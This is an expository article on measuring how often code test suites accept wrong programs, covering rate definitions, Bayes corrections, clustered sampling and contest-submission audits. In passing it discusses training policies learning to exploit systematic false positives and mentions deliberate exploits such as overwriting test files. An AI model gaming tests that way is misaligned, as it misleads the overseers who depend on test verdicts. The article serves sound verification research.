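# Measuring how often code test suites accept incorrect programs

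## What it means for tests to accept a wrong program

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. Programmers write test suites to catch mistakes. Researchers also use them to grade code written by language models, and AI developers use them to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the rewarded attempts become more likely. Both of these newer uses treat a program that passes as correct, although some passing programs are wrong. This problem has become more pressing as models improve. The Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that coding agents now produce complex candidate solutions easily, and that checking those solutions reliably has become the harder problem.

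### A program that passes and is wrong

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the suite has two tests. The program should return 2 on [1, 2, 3] and 4 on [5, 1, 4]. The Python expression `sorted(l)[-2]`, which sorts the list in ascending order and takes the second element from the end, passes both tests. But on [3, 3, 1] it returns 3 instead of 1, because sorting keeps both copies of the 3. The suite accepts this wrong program because neither test list contains a repeated number.

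Adding [3, 3, 1] → 1 as a third test would catch this program but miss others. For example, a program could scan the list once and keep the two largest distinct values so far, with both starting at zero. It would pass all three tests but return 0 on [-1, -2, -3], where the answer is -2. A fourth test with negative numbers would catch that program, but no finite suite can catch every wrong program, because there are infinitely many lists. One can always write a program that stores the expected answer to each tested input and returns 0 for every other list. That program passes the suite and is wrong on nearly every untested list.

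Even when a program has a finite number of possible inputs, there are usually too many to test them all. In *On the reliability of programs*, Edsger Dijkstra gave the example of the multiplication instruction on a machine with 27-bit words. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and testing them at 2^14 per second would take about 30,000 years. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, at least when the tester looks only at the program's inputs and outputs. His remedy was to reason about the program's structure, which a test suite that grades a model's code by its behaviour does not do.

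According to Zhu, Hall and May's 1997 survey, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Goodenough and Gerhart proposed in the 1970s that a thorough test should be one whose success implies that the program has no errors. Howden showed soon afterwards that no computable criterion meets their conditions for such a test. Researchers turned to practical approximations such as statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. Coverage is useful, but the two tests above achieve full coverage of `sorted(l)[-2]`, which is a single statement, and still miss the bug.

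Every test suite accepts some wrong programs, so the useful measure is how often it accepts the ones that people and models actually write. `sorted(l)[-2]` is an ordinary mistake, but the program with stored answers matters only if a person or a training process has a reason to produce it.

### False positives, false negatives and ground truth

A false positive is an incorrect program that passes every test in the suite. A false negative is a correct program that the suite rejects. For example, suppose the suite for the second-largest number also expected `None` for the list [7]. The task statement doesn't say what to do when a list has only one distinct number, so a program could reasonably raise an error there, but the suite would reject it. Adding tests tends to reduce false positives but increase false negatives, because each new test may catch another wrong program but may also require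 something the task doesn't specify.

Both definitions depend on knowing which programs are correct. Ground truth here means the evidence used to decide that, other than the test suite being measured. Deciding also involves a choice about what the task requires, and Gupta and Joshi (2026) make the same point about automatic rewards in general in *Checking the Checkers*. For example, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes DeepMind's system for contest problems, uses a separate term, "slow positives", for accepted programs that compute the right answers but would exceed the time or memory limits on larger inputs. These programs are wrong only if the limits are part of the task.

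A reference solution is a program that the task's creators consider correct. A hidden test is one that whoever writes a program cannot see while writing it. Hiding the tests prevents a program from passing with stored answers, because the tests must be known in advance to store them. The incorrect program `sorted(l)[-2]` can still pass, because it can be written without seeing the tests.

### Contest problems and repository tasks

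Most of the measurements use two kinds of task. One is the programming contest, where competitors get a problem statement, the input and output format, and one or more example tests. They submit a whole program, and a server runs it on hidden tests and compares its output with the expected output. The problem counts as solved only if the program passes every test. The statement is meant to settle which outputs are correct for every legal input, so disputes about correctness are fairly rare.

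The other kind of task comes from a real software project. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known collection, *SWE-bench*, from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue (a bug report or a feature request), changed the project's test files, and made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, which averages about 438,000 lines, and must produce a patch (an edit to that code). The fix that the developers merged is called the reference patch, or gold patch.

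Two groups of hidden tests then decide the outcome. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the patch is applied. The pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which guards against patches that break existing behaviour. A typical SWE-bench task has 51 of these. A patch that fails any test in either group is rejected. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes the official protocol as counting a partial fix the same as no fix.

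Strict scoring does not make the tests complete. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, point out that collections of this kind admit a task after checking only that the reference patch passes and the original code fails. This check shows that a patch can pass, but not whether other correct patches would pass or wrong ones would fail. Their audit of SWE-Gym, a training collection built in the same way, found examples of both errors. In a task from the data library pandas, a model's patch passed every original test while ignoring an option called `into`. In a task from the tool DVC, the test relied on a private method and a private flag that the issue never mentioned, so a correct fix could fail.

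Ground truth is harder to establish here than in a contest, because an issue is often only a few paragraphs written by a user and may leave several reasonable behaviours open. Zhang and colleagues call a patch correct if it resolves the problem as the statement describes it and breaks no existing behaviour. This definition is sensible, but applying it takes judgment.

### How a pass becomes a reward

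In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. For each task, it defines a probability distribution over the programs it might write. Training draws several programs from the policy, runs the tests on each, and usually gives a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Some recipes instead use the fraction of tests passed as the reward. A false positive receives the full reward under either scheme.

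A common way to turn these rewards into a training signal is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematical language model from the company DeepSeek. GRPO scores each program against the other programs in its group, meaning those drawn for the same task. With n programs and rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of program i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

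where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the program more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token (word fragment) of the program receives the same advantage, so training has no way to reward the sound part of a program and penalise the bug.

Suppose the policy writes four programs to find the second-largest number, and the original two tests determine the reward. The last column of the table gives the advantages that correct verdicts would have produced.

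| Program | Output on the two tests | Correct? | Reward | Advantage | Advantage under a perfect verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorted(set(l))[-2]` | 2, 4 | yes | 1 | +1 | +1.73 |
| `sorted(l)[-2]` | 2, 4 | no | 1 | +1 | −0.58 |
| `l[-2]` | 2, 1 | no | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
| `max(l)` | 3, 5 | no | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct program and the false positive get the same advantage of +1. The correct program's advantage would have been 1.73 if it had been the only one of the four to pass. If the policy had not found the correct program and only the false positive had passed, the false positive would have received the 1.73. If all four programs had passed, every reward would have equalled the mean and the policy would have learned nothing from the group, regardless of how many programs were correct. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO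 amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

### An error that repeats

The suite wrongly accepts `sorted(l)[-2]` every time the program is run on the same two tests. Much of the research on unreliable rewards, by contrast, models errors as random flips of the verdict.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran experiments of that type in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They flipped test results with a fixed probability p and redrew the flips each time training returned to a task. A program whose true reward is r then has an expected reward of p + (1 − 2p)r. With p at 10%, a correct program averages 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so the correct program scores far higher over many attempts. But under the two-test suite, `sorted(set(l))[-2]` and `sorted(l)[-2]` both receive exactly 1 every time, so averaging can't separate them. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled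 noise does not model persistent blind spots in a checker.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if, once we know whether the output is truly correct, the error does not depend on the task or the output. Otherwise, it is systematic. A policy can learn to produce outputs that trigger systematic errors, but it can't learn to trigger random ones. In the paper's experiments on arithmetic tasks, the outcome of training depended on the pattern of false positives, not on the overall error rate.

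The suite in the table accepts one of the three wrong programs. A checker with random errors, of the kind that *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses with one acceptance probability for all wrong programs, could have the same acceptance rate on average by accepting each wrong program one time in three. The real suite, by contrast, never accepts `max(l)` and always accepts `sorted(l)[-2]`, so a policy that drifts towards the latter is rewarded every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, calls these natural false positives. They look like honest attempts, unlike deliberate exploits such as overwriting the test files.

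### Where the ground truth comes from, and what the measurement is for

To measure a suite, one needs programs whose correctness is known from some other evidence. There are four main sources of that evidence:

- Rejected contest submissions: contest sites judge every program they receive, and the dataset released with AlphaCode includes human submissions that failed alongside ones that succeeded.
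- Wrong programs made for the purpose: a researcher can sample faulty attempts from a model, or edit a correct program so as to plant a fault in it.
- Stronger tests: a researcher can re-run accepted programs on a larger suite for the same task, as Zhang does with a set of basic Python problems called MBPP, which has about three tests per task, and its extension MBPP+, which has about 105.
- The reference patch: a differential test runs two programs on the same input and reports whether their behaviour differs, and *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) uses such tests to compare accepted patches with the ones that developers merged.

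All of these methods are sometimes wrong. For example, a planted edit may leave the program's behaviour unchanged, and a patch may differ from the reference patch but still be correct.

People want the measurement for different reasons. Someone choosing training tasks wants to know which tasks reward wrong code, so they can repair or drop them. Zhang and colleagues stress that the share of attempts that pass can't answer this, because it shows that a task yields reward but not whether the reward is deserved. A reader of benchmark scores wants to correct them for wrong programs that passed. If a model passes 60% of tasks and one in ten of its accepted programs is wrong, it has really solved 54%, and another model with the same score may have solved more or fewer. A maintainer deciding where to add tests needs the accepted wrong program itself and an input on which it fails, because that input,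 like [3, 3, 1] above, is the missing test. These uses require different numbers, and researchers use "false-positive rate" for more than one of them.

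## Choosing the rate and stating its uncertainty

A "false-positive rate of 5%" can mean that a test suite accepts 5% of incorrect programs, that 5% of the programs it accepts are incorrect, or that 5% of the tasks in a collection have tests that accept at least one incorrect program. These figures can differ by a factor of ten on the same data, so readers need to know which one a paper reports.

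### Three rates that share a name

| Quantity | How to compute it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | accepted wrong programs ÷ all wrong programs | How well do the tests catch mistakes? |
| Wrong share of passes | accepted wrong programs ÷ all accepted programs | How far can one trust a pass? |
| Task-level rate | tasks known to accept a wrong program ÷ all tasks examined | How many tasks need repair? |

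In the strict sense, the false-positive rate is P(pass | wrong), the probability that a wrong program passes. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses the term this way in a study of faulty reward checkers. This rate suits comparing two suites for the same tasks or checking whether new tests have helped. It depends on which wrong programs are in the pool (the fixed collection of programs used for the measurement), but not on how many correct programs the pool contains.

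P(wrong | pass) is the share of passing programs that are wrong. Readers of benchmark scores and developers who reward each pass need this rate, while curators of training tasks need the task-level rate.

Papers use other names for the same quantities. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* calls the wrong share of passes the "false positive rate", and Zhang calls it "leakiness" when it is measured on a single task. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, report precision, which is one minus this share. Software testers often use "false positive" in the opposite sense, because for them a positive result is an alarm. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), a false positive is a test that fails on code with no defect.

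The task-level rate is usually much higher than the false-positive rate, because a task counts if its suite accepts even one wrong program. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates on 270 contest problems with an average of 41 wrong human submissions each. The suites from the paper's main method rejected 90.6% of the wrong programs, for a false-positive rate of 9.4%. But they rejected every wrong program on only 32.6% of the problems, so the task-level rate was 67.4%.

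The task-level rate also rises with the effort spent looking for accepted wrong programs, so the measured rate is a lower bound. If a suite accepted each wrong program independently with a probability of 5%, a pool of 20 wrong programs would expose it 64% of the time, and a pool of 100 would do so 99% of the time. In *CodeAssay* (2026), an audited benchmark for code generation, a reviewer demonstrated an accepted wrong solution for 59 of 138 tasks, but the tests for 111 tasks were marked for revision or rejection under the audit's rubric.

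One paper can report more than one of these rates. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, reports a task-level rate of 22.4% and a wrong share of passes of 6.9%. The task-level rate comes from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench, where 11 of 49 tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference patch. A model searched for those patches, and Rajan says that such a rate should be reported with the model's name. The wrong share of passes comes from a public training set, where 60 of 873 accepted patches were wrong.

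### Why one error rate is not enough

A suite gives each program a yes-or-no verdict, so one can score it like any other binary classifier. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of problems from major programming contests, does this with two rates:

True positive rate (TPR) = accepted correct programs / all correct programs

True negative rate (TNR) = rejected wrong programs / all wrong programs

The false-positive rate is 1 − TNR. A suite that rejects every program is useless but has a false-positive rate of zero. Its TPR, which is also zero, reveals the problem.

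Some real suites come close to this extreme. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored the tests of CodeContests, the dataset released with AlphaCode, on 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of them, the tests rejected at least 90% of the wrong programs and at least 90% of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues found two main causes. Many test inputs broke the problem's rules, and the dataset had no way to recognise alternative answers on problems that allow several. Ranking by TNR alone would put these problems near the top.

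Ray replayed 80 wrong tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software) through the open-source validator jsonschema. The validator accepted none, but only because it could not parse any of them. The set contained no correct calls, so the rate at which the validator rejects correct calls had a denominator of zero. Ray reports that rate as "N/A" rather than 0%, and separately reports how many inputs the validator could parse.

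Bad tests can also inflate the TNR by a small amount. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) removed invalid inputs from the tests for 1,000 contest problems, and the TNR fell from 82.18% to 82.08% because some wrong programs had failed only on those inputs.

A fall in the TPR is harder to interpret. On another 1,000 problems, Shi and colleagues added tests aimed at particular wrong programs. The TNR rose from 85.72% to 96.31%, while the TPR fell from 96.02% to 95.86%. They argue that the TPR fell because the new tests rejected programs wrongly labelled correct. This is plausible, because every new input had to obey the problem's rules and the standard solution had to pass it. But an unfair test would lower the TPR in the same way, so distinguishing the two causes requires inspecting the rejected programs.

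One can always improve either rate at the expense of the other, so it helps to fix one and compare the other. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) recommends something similar for precision and recall. For test suites, one could compare TNRs only among suites that accept at least 95% of correct programs.

### How the mix of programs changes the meaning of a pass

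Suppose a suite accepts 95% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones. The table applies it to two pools.

| | Correct programs | Correct and accepted | Wrong programs | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 300 | 285 | 700 | 35 | 35 / 320 = 10.9% |
| Pool B | 100 | 95 | 1,900 | 95 | 95 / 190 = 50% |

The tests and their error rates are the same in both rows. The share of passing programs that are wrong rises from 10.9% to 50% only because 95% of the programs in pool B are wrong, compared with 70% in pool A.

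The general relation is Bayes' rule. Let w be the share of programs in the pool that are wrong, f the false-positive rate and t the TPR. A fraction f·w of all programs are wrong and pass, and a fraction t·(1 − w) are correct and pass. So

P(wrong | pass) = f·w / (f·w + t·(1 − w))

The same relation is easier to use as odds:

odds of wrong after a pass = odds of wrong before × f / t

In the example, f / t is 1/19. The odds for pool A start at 7 to 3 and end at 7 to 57, and those for pool B start at 19 to 1 and end at 1 to 1. If f equalled t, a pass would leave the odds unchanged, so the tests would provide no information about correctness.

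A weak model on hard tasks writes mostly wrong programs, so its programs that pass the tests are the least reliable. He et al. ran tests made by the CodeContests method on programs from several models. On the hardest problems, 89% of the accepted programs from a 7-billion-parameter model were wrong, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) also found that weaker models were more prone to false positives.

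The mix is probably only part of the explanation, because the false-positive rate can also depend on who wrote the programs. He et al. found that 30.0% of the models' wrong programs failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the wrong programs people wrote, and small test inputs tend to miss slow programs. Readers can't separate these two effects if a paper reports only the share of passing programs that are wrong.

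Bayes' rule also lets a reader correct a benchmark score. If a model's true share of correct programs is c, its pass rate is a = t·c + f·(1 − c), which rearranges to

c = (a − f) / (t − f)

For pool A, a is 32%, and the formula returns (0.32 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 30%, as it should. The correction needs both error rates and assumes they are the same for the new model's programs as for the pool.

A score can also be nearly right while many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. After the *CodeAssay* audit, regrading changed 170 of 1,890 verdicts. It turned 83 passes into failures and 87 failures into passes, so the number of passes rose by only four.

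### Averaging over programs or over tasks

Suppose a researcher collects a total of 200 wrong programs for two tasks. The first task has 180 wrong programs, all different, and its tests accept 9 of them. The second has 20, and its tests accept 10. Those 10 are copies of one program, while the 10 that the tests reject are all different.

| Average | Calculation | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
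| Pooled over all samples | 19 / 200 | 9.5% |
| Over distinct programs | 10 / 191 | 5.2% |
| Over tasks | (5% + 50%) / 2 | 27.5% |

The right average depends on the purpose. Pooling gives the most weight to the task with the most wrong programs. A per-task average is closer to the rate in training when a policy is trained on all tasks equally often. Counting distinct programs suits a maintainer who wants to know how many different mistakes the tests miss, but it would mislead someone studying rewards, because every copy of an accepted program earns a reward.

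The choice of rate matters in real data. Zhang examined 2,821 programs that had passed the original MBPP tests but failed the larger MBPP+ suite, and asked how many contained a real bug rather than failing because an extra test was defective. The share with a real bug was 47.6% when every record counted equally, 48.8% when each distinct program counted once, and 80.8% when averaged over tasks. Tasks with many of these programs had a lower share of real bugs, which lowered the pooled figure.

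A per-task average has to leave out any task whose rate is undefined. The false-positive rate is undefined for a task with no wrong programs in the pool, and the share of passing programs that are wrong is undefined for a task that no program passes. These are often the easiest and hardest tasks, so a paper should report how many it left out.

### Why programs from one task are not independent

If a model writes `sorted(l)[-2]` fifty times, the fifty passes reveal only one gap in the two-test suite from the earlier example. Even programs with different code often contain the same mistake, and all programs for a task run against the same tests.

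The figures from Ma and colleagues show that false positives cluster strongly in certain test suites. If each problem had 41 wrong programs, and each program had an independent 9.4% chance of passing, fewer than 2% of the suites would reject all of their wrong programs. The actual figure was 32.6%.

A standard formula from survey sampling, due to Leslie Kish, estimates how much information clustering removes. Ma and colleagues apply it to correlated tests, but it works for correlated programs too:

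effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here n is the total number of programs, m is the number per task, and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two programs from the same task. With 100 tasks, 20 wrong programs per task and a correlation of 0.3, the 2,000 programs estimate the rate about as precisely as 300 independent ones would.

Resampling by task, also called a cluster bootstrap, gives an interval without requiring an estimate of ρ. The analyst draws tasks at random from the original set, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original. Some tasks therefore appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then computes the rate using all the programs from each drawn task, and repeats the whole process several thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

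Zhang used this method for the 47.6% figure and got an interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. Treating the 2,821 programs as independent would have given roughly 45.7% to 49.4%, which Zhang calls wrong. The wider interval is about what 66 independent programs would give.

Taking only one program from each task avoids the problem but discards data. Rajan did this for the 873 accepted patches. Tasks from the same software project may still resemble one another, in which case resampling whole projects is safer. Neither approach helps much with only a handful of tasks or projects.

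### When no false positive turns up

Resampling fails when the count is zero, because every resample also contains zero false positives and the interval shrinks to nothing. The exact binomial bound still works. If the true rate is f, the probability of seeing no false positives among n independent programs is (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is the value of f at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

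upper bound = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

The sample size n is the number of wrong programs tested for a false-positive rate, or the number of accepted programs checked for the share of passes that are wrong.

| Programs checked, none a false positive | The true rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 100 | 3.6% |

Getting the bound below 1% takes about 370 programs.

Zhang needed this bound to explain an odd result. Before training, an audit drew 16 programs per task from the model and found no false positives on three tasks. During training, more than half of the rewarded programs on those tasks were false positives. The problem may have existed before training. Only one, four and one of the 16 audited programs had passed the tests on the three tasks, so the audit could not rule out true false-positive rates as high as 98%, 60% and 98% among passing programs.

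The formula assumes independent programs, so it is less reliable when programs are clustered. If 100 programs come from 10 tasks, and programs for the same task tend to pass or fail together, they may provide little more information than 10 independent programs. The bound is then about 31%.

The bound also holds only for programs drawn from the same distribution as the ones checked. It does not apply to model-written programs if the checked programs were human submissions, or to a model's programs after training if the checked ones were written before it.

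The assumption of random sampling holds even less when the tests were written to fail the wrong programs in the pool. *AetherCode* reports a TPR and a TNR of 100% on its collected solutions, with as few as 20 wrong programs for some problems. If the tests for one problem rejected 20 randomly drawn wrong programs, they could still plausibly accept 17% of all wrong programs. But experts wrote tests specifically to make the collected programs fail, so the perfect TNR is almost no evidence of how often the tests accept other wrong programs. *AetherCode* acknowledges that a perfect score may not be enough when a problem has fewer than 50 wrong programs, and experienced problem-setters reviewed all its tests by hand.

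### What a report should state

A reader needs at least five pieces of information to use a measured rate. Rajan supplies all of them for the 6.9% figure:

- Rate: the wrong share of passes, given as a count, 60 of 873.
- Unit: one accepted patch per task.
- Pool: patches from the training data of a coding agent called SWE-agent-LM, covering 12 software projects that were not a random sample of the 123 available. The pool leaves out patches that matched the reference patch, so the wrong share of all accepted patches would be somewhat lower.
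- Ground truth: the patch behaved differently from the reference patch on an input that the issue describes, and a model then judged it to be a wrong fix. No person labelled any of the cases.
- Interval: 5.4% to 8.7%. This covers sampling error but not mistakes in the labels. A second model marked another 32 patches as wrong, and counting every patch that either model marked would raise the rate to 10.5%.

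## Scoring tests on rejected contest submissions

Contest sites judge millions of programs, but most keep their official tests private, so anyone who wants to train or grade models on contest problems has to write new tests. Submissions that a site rejected are a convenient way to check those tests. If the new tests accept a program that the site rejected, they have probably missed a bug.

### From judge verdicts to two error rates

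The measurement has five steps:

1. Collect submissions with the site's verdict on each. The contest site Codeforces also gives the type of failure and the number of the test where it happened. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), which collected 200 rejected submissions per problem, used this information to sort them into easy, medium and hard cases, because later tests tend to catch subtler mistakes.
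2. Separate wrong answers and crashes from timeouts. A timeout depends partly on the machine, so it is weaker evidence of a bug.
3. Sample submissions from each problem, with a cap so that popular problems don't dominate.
4. Re-run every sampled program on the new tests under one harness, meaning the software that compiles and runs each program and checks its output.
5. Compute the TNR from the rejected submissions and the TPR from the accepted ones.

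Wang and colleagues used this design without the second step to compare the original CodeContests tests with their replacements, CodeContests+. They took up to 100 accepted and 100 rejected submissions per problem and kept the problems with at least 10 of each, which left 10,166 problems and 1.72 million submissions. At about 200 tests per submission, this took more than 300 million program runs, which they spread over a cluster with 25,000 processor cores. Each run had two cores to itself so that other programs would not slow it down. The CodeContests data labels submissions only as correct or incorrect, so the incorrect submissions include some that were merely too slow.

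On the 4,000 or more problems where the original tests rejected nearly everything, their TPR was at most 0.1 and their TNR at least 0.9. Invalid inputs were one main cause. To find them, Wang and colleagues had a language model write a validator for each problem, a program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests passed. The dataset's creators had produced these tests by mutation, making random changes to existing inputs, which can easily break a rule. For example, a problem may involve ordering tasks whose dependencies contain no loops. If a mutation adds a loop, no correct answer exists, and a correct program may crash or print something meaningless.

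The 67.1% figure depends on the validators being correct. Wang and colleagues ran each validator on the problem's example inputs, which catches some validators that are too strict, but they had no automatic way to find validators that miss a rule. Shi and colleagues later refined the validators for a sample of 2,000 problems and found that 71.4% of the CodeContests tests were valid, so the original figure seems about right.

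The other cause was missing checkers. A checker is a program that decides whether an output is acceptable. A problem needs its own checker if it has more than one correct answer, as about a quarter of Codeforces problems do. CodeContests+ has valid inputs and checkers. Its smallest version has about 25 tests per problem, compared with 101 in CodeContests, but it had over 80% more problems on which both rates were high than CodeContests did. Wang and colleagues also found that the better tests helped in reinforcement learning.

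### Why the same tests get different scores

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (*CodeContests-O*, 2026) and Shi and colleagues each re-scored three sets of tests, including HardTests, the dataset that accompanies HARDTESTGEN. Shi and colleagues' figures cover only problems that need no special checker.

| Tests | Cai and colleagues: TPR / TNR | Shi and colleagues: TPR / TNR |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2% / 81.5% | 99.0% / 76.3% |
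| HardTests | 68.1% / 89.2% | 98.3% / 79.3% |
| CodeContests+ (largest version for Cai and colleagues) | 83.8% / 89.4% | 96.0% / 85.7% |

The results from Wang and colleagues imply a third value for the average TPR per problem on CodeContests. If 4,000 of the 10,166 problems have a TPR of at most 0.1, the average cannot exceed about 65%.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each group prepared the data. Before scoring, Shi and colleagues removed invalid inputs, which are a main reason tests reject correct programs, and reproduced the Windows compiler setup that Codeforces uses. Cai and colleagues kept the invalid inputs but dropped any submission that failed to run on the public example tests and any accepted submission that gave a wrong answer on them. The problems also differ, so one can't say how much each choice contributed. But the choices clearly matter, since HardTests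 and CodeContests+ have almost the same TNR in one column and differ by more than six points in the other. A TNR from one paper is therefore not comparable with a TNR from another, even for the same tests.

When the official tests are available, re-running them shows how much error the harness adds. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did this for 106 problems from the Japanese site AtCoder, using 26,682 submissions that AtCoder had rejected. The official tests should have caught all of these submissions, but they caught 93.6%. Of the 1,696 they missed, 90.9% failed only by running out of time, which the study does not count as a bug because the problem setter's intention is unknown. The other 154 passed every official test because the new environment changed the verdict.

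Those 154 programs are 0.58% of the pool. The real share of changed verdicts may be higher, because the pool includes only programs that gave a wrong answer or crashed on at least one suite in the study. A researcher who measures a false-positive rate of 0.5% with a similar harness can't tell whether the tests or the harness caused it.

### Bugs that the official tests miss

A submission enters the pool of wrong programs only if it failed at least one official test. The official suite therefore has a false-positive rate of zero on this pool, apart from harness errors, no matter how many wrong programs it actually accepts. Statisticians call this kind of sample truncated. Some accepted submissions are also buggy, but this method counts them as correct.

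Let g be the official suite's real false-positive rate. The new suite's real rate is then

f = (1 − g) × f_caught + g × f_missed

where f_caught is the rate at which the new suite accepts wrong programs that the official tests catch, and f_missed is the rate for wrong programs that they miss. The contest pool measures only f_caught. Suppose the official tests miss 4% of wrong programs, and the new suite accepts 5% of the programs they catch and 75% of the ones they miss. The measurement gives 5%, but the real rate is 4.8% + 3% = 7.8%.

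f_missed is probably larger than f_caught, because bugs that the official tests miss often appear only on unusual inputs. By the formula, though, f can exceed f_caught by at most g. Truncation therefore matters little for a weak suite that accepts 20% of the pool, but it matters a great deal for a strong suite that accepts almost none of it, because most of the strong suite's false positives may be programs that the pool leaves out.

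The value of g depends on who writes the programs. Official tests target the mistakes that human contestants make, and models make somewhat different mistakes, so a small g for contestants doesn't guarantee a small g for a model.

Truncation also distorts the TPR, which falls whenever a new test exposes a real bug in an accepted submission. Xie and colleagues point out that this can make tests worse when an automatic process tries to raise the TPR. Cai and colleagues have a model revise its tests after seeing which accepted submissions they reject, so the model may remove a test because it exposed a bug that the official suite missed.

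### Many submissions, few distinct mistakes

Contestants often make the same mistake, so a pool of a thousand rejected submissions may contain only a few dozen different mistakes. Tests that catch the common mistakes will score well even if they miss all the rare ones. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TC-Bench, a benchmark built to remove this repetition.

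Each problem has a matrix with one row per wrong program and one column per official test. An entry is 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes. Filling in the matrix requires the result of every program on every official test, so problems with incomplete results were excluded.

The rank of the matrix is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. A set of this kind and size is called a basis, and every other row is a weighted sum of its rows. Luo and colleagues treat the rank as the number of independent error patterns, and for each problem they keep a set of wrong programs whose rows form a basis.

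A matrix usually has many bases, and they want the one whose programs fail on the most different tests. They measure the overlap between two programs by Jaccard similarity:

J(a, b) = tests that both programs fail / tests that at least one of them fails

The goal is to find the basis with the lowest average J over all pairs. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard (no known method is fast on every large case), so WrongSelect searches for an approximate solution. It starts from a random basis and considers every swap of one program in the basis for one outside it that still leaves a basis. It makes the swap that lowers the average most and repeats until no swap lowers it further. It then restarts from other random bases and keeps the best result overall.

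The paper gives an example with three wrong programs and three tests:

| Wrong program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Row Q is the sum of rows P and R, so the rank is 2 and any two rows form a basis. Suppose the search starts with P and Q. They share one failed test out of two, so J is 0.5. Replacing P with R also gives 0.5, which is no improvement. Replacing Q with R leaves P and R, which share no failed test, so J is 0 and the search stops.

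On real data, the reduction is large:

| Stage | Problems | Wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete results on the official tests | 1,763 | 554,056 |
| Only C++ programs that gave a wrong answer | 1,698 | 282,458 |
| After filtering | 1,133 | 33,846 |
| After WrongSelect | 1,133 | 13,400 |
| Final benchmark | 877 | 9,347 |

The filtering removed programs that failed more than 80% of the tests, since almost any suite would catch them. It also removed problems with a test that every wrong program failed, and problems with a rank below 5.

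Luo and colleagues then had 13 models write tests by five methods. The best combination, Claude 4 with the HARDTESTGEN method, caught 62.96% of the wrong programs, a false-positive rate of about 37%. Luo and colleagues also raised the number of tests per problem from the rank to five times the rank. Adding tests helped, but most of the gain came from the first doubling.

The choice of pool had a much larger effect. On a subset of 100 problems, one method's tests caught nearly 100% of the wrong programs in the full set but only a little over 50% of those in TC-Bench. A random sample of 20 wrong programs per problem gave scores close to the full set's, because it repeats the common mistakes in the same proportions. The full-set score measures how many rejected submissions the tests would catch, while the TC-Bench score shows how well they cover a varied set of harder errors, which is more useful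 for comparing strong test generators.

### What a rank basis leaves out

Luo and colleagues describe the basis as spanning all the distinct error patterns of a problem. This is true of the matrix in the linear-algebra sense, but a suite that rejects every program in the basis may still accept other wrong programs.

One of their claims about rank is correct. The number of official tests needed to catch the whole pool is never more than the rank, because a set of that many tests can be chosen so that their columns form a basis for the column space. Every other column is a weighted sum of these, so a program that passed all the chosen tests would have a 0 in every column. The pool contains no such program, because every program in it failed at least one official test.

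The same reasoning fails when one selects programs instead of tests. Consider four wrong programs:

| Wrong program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

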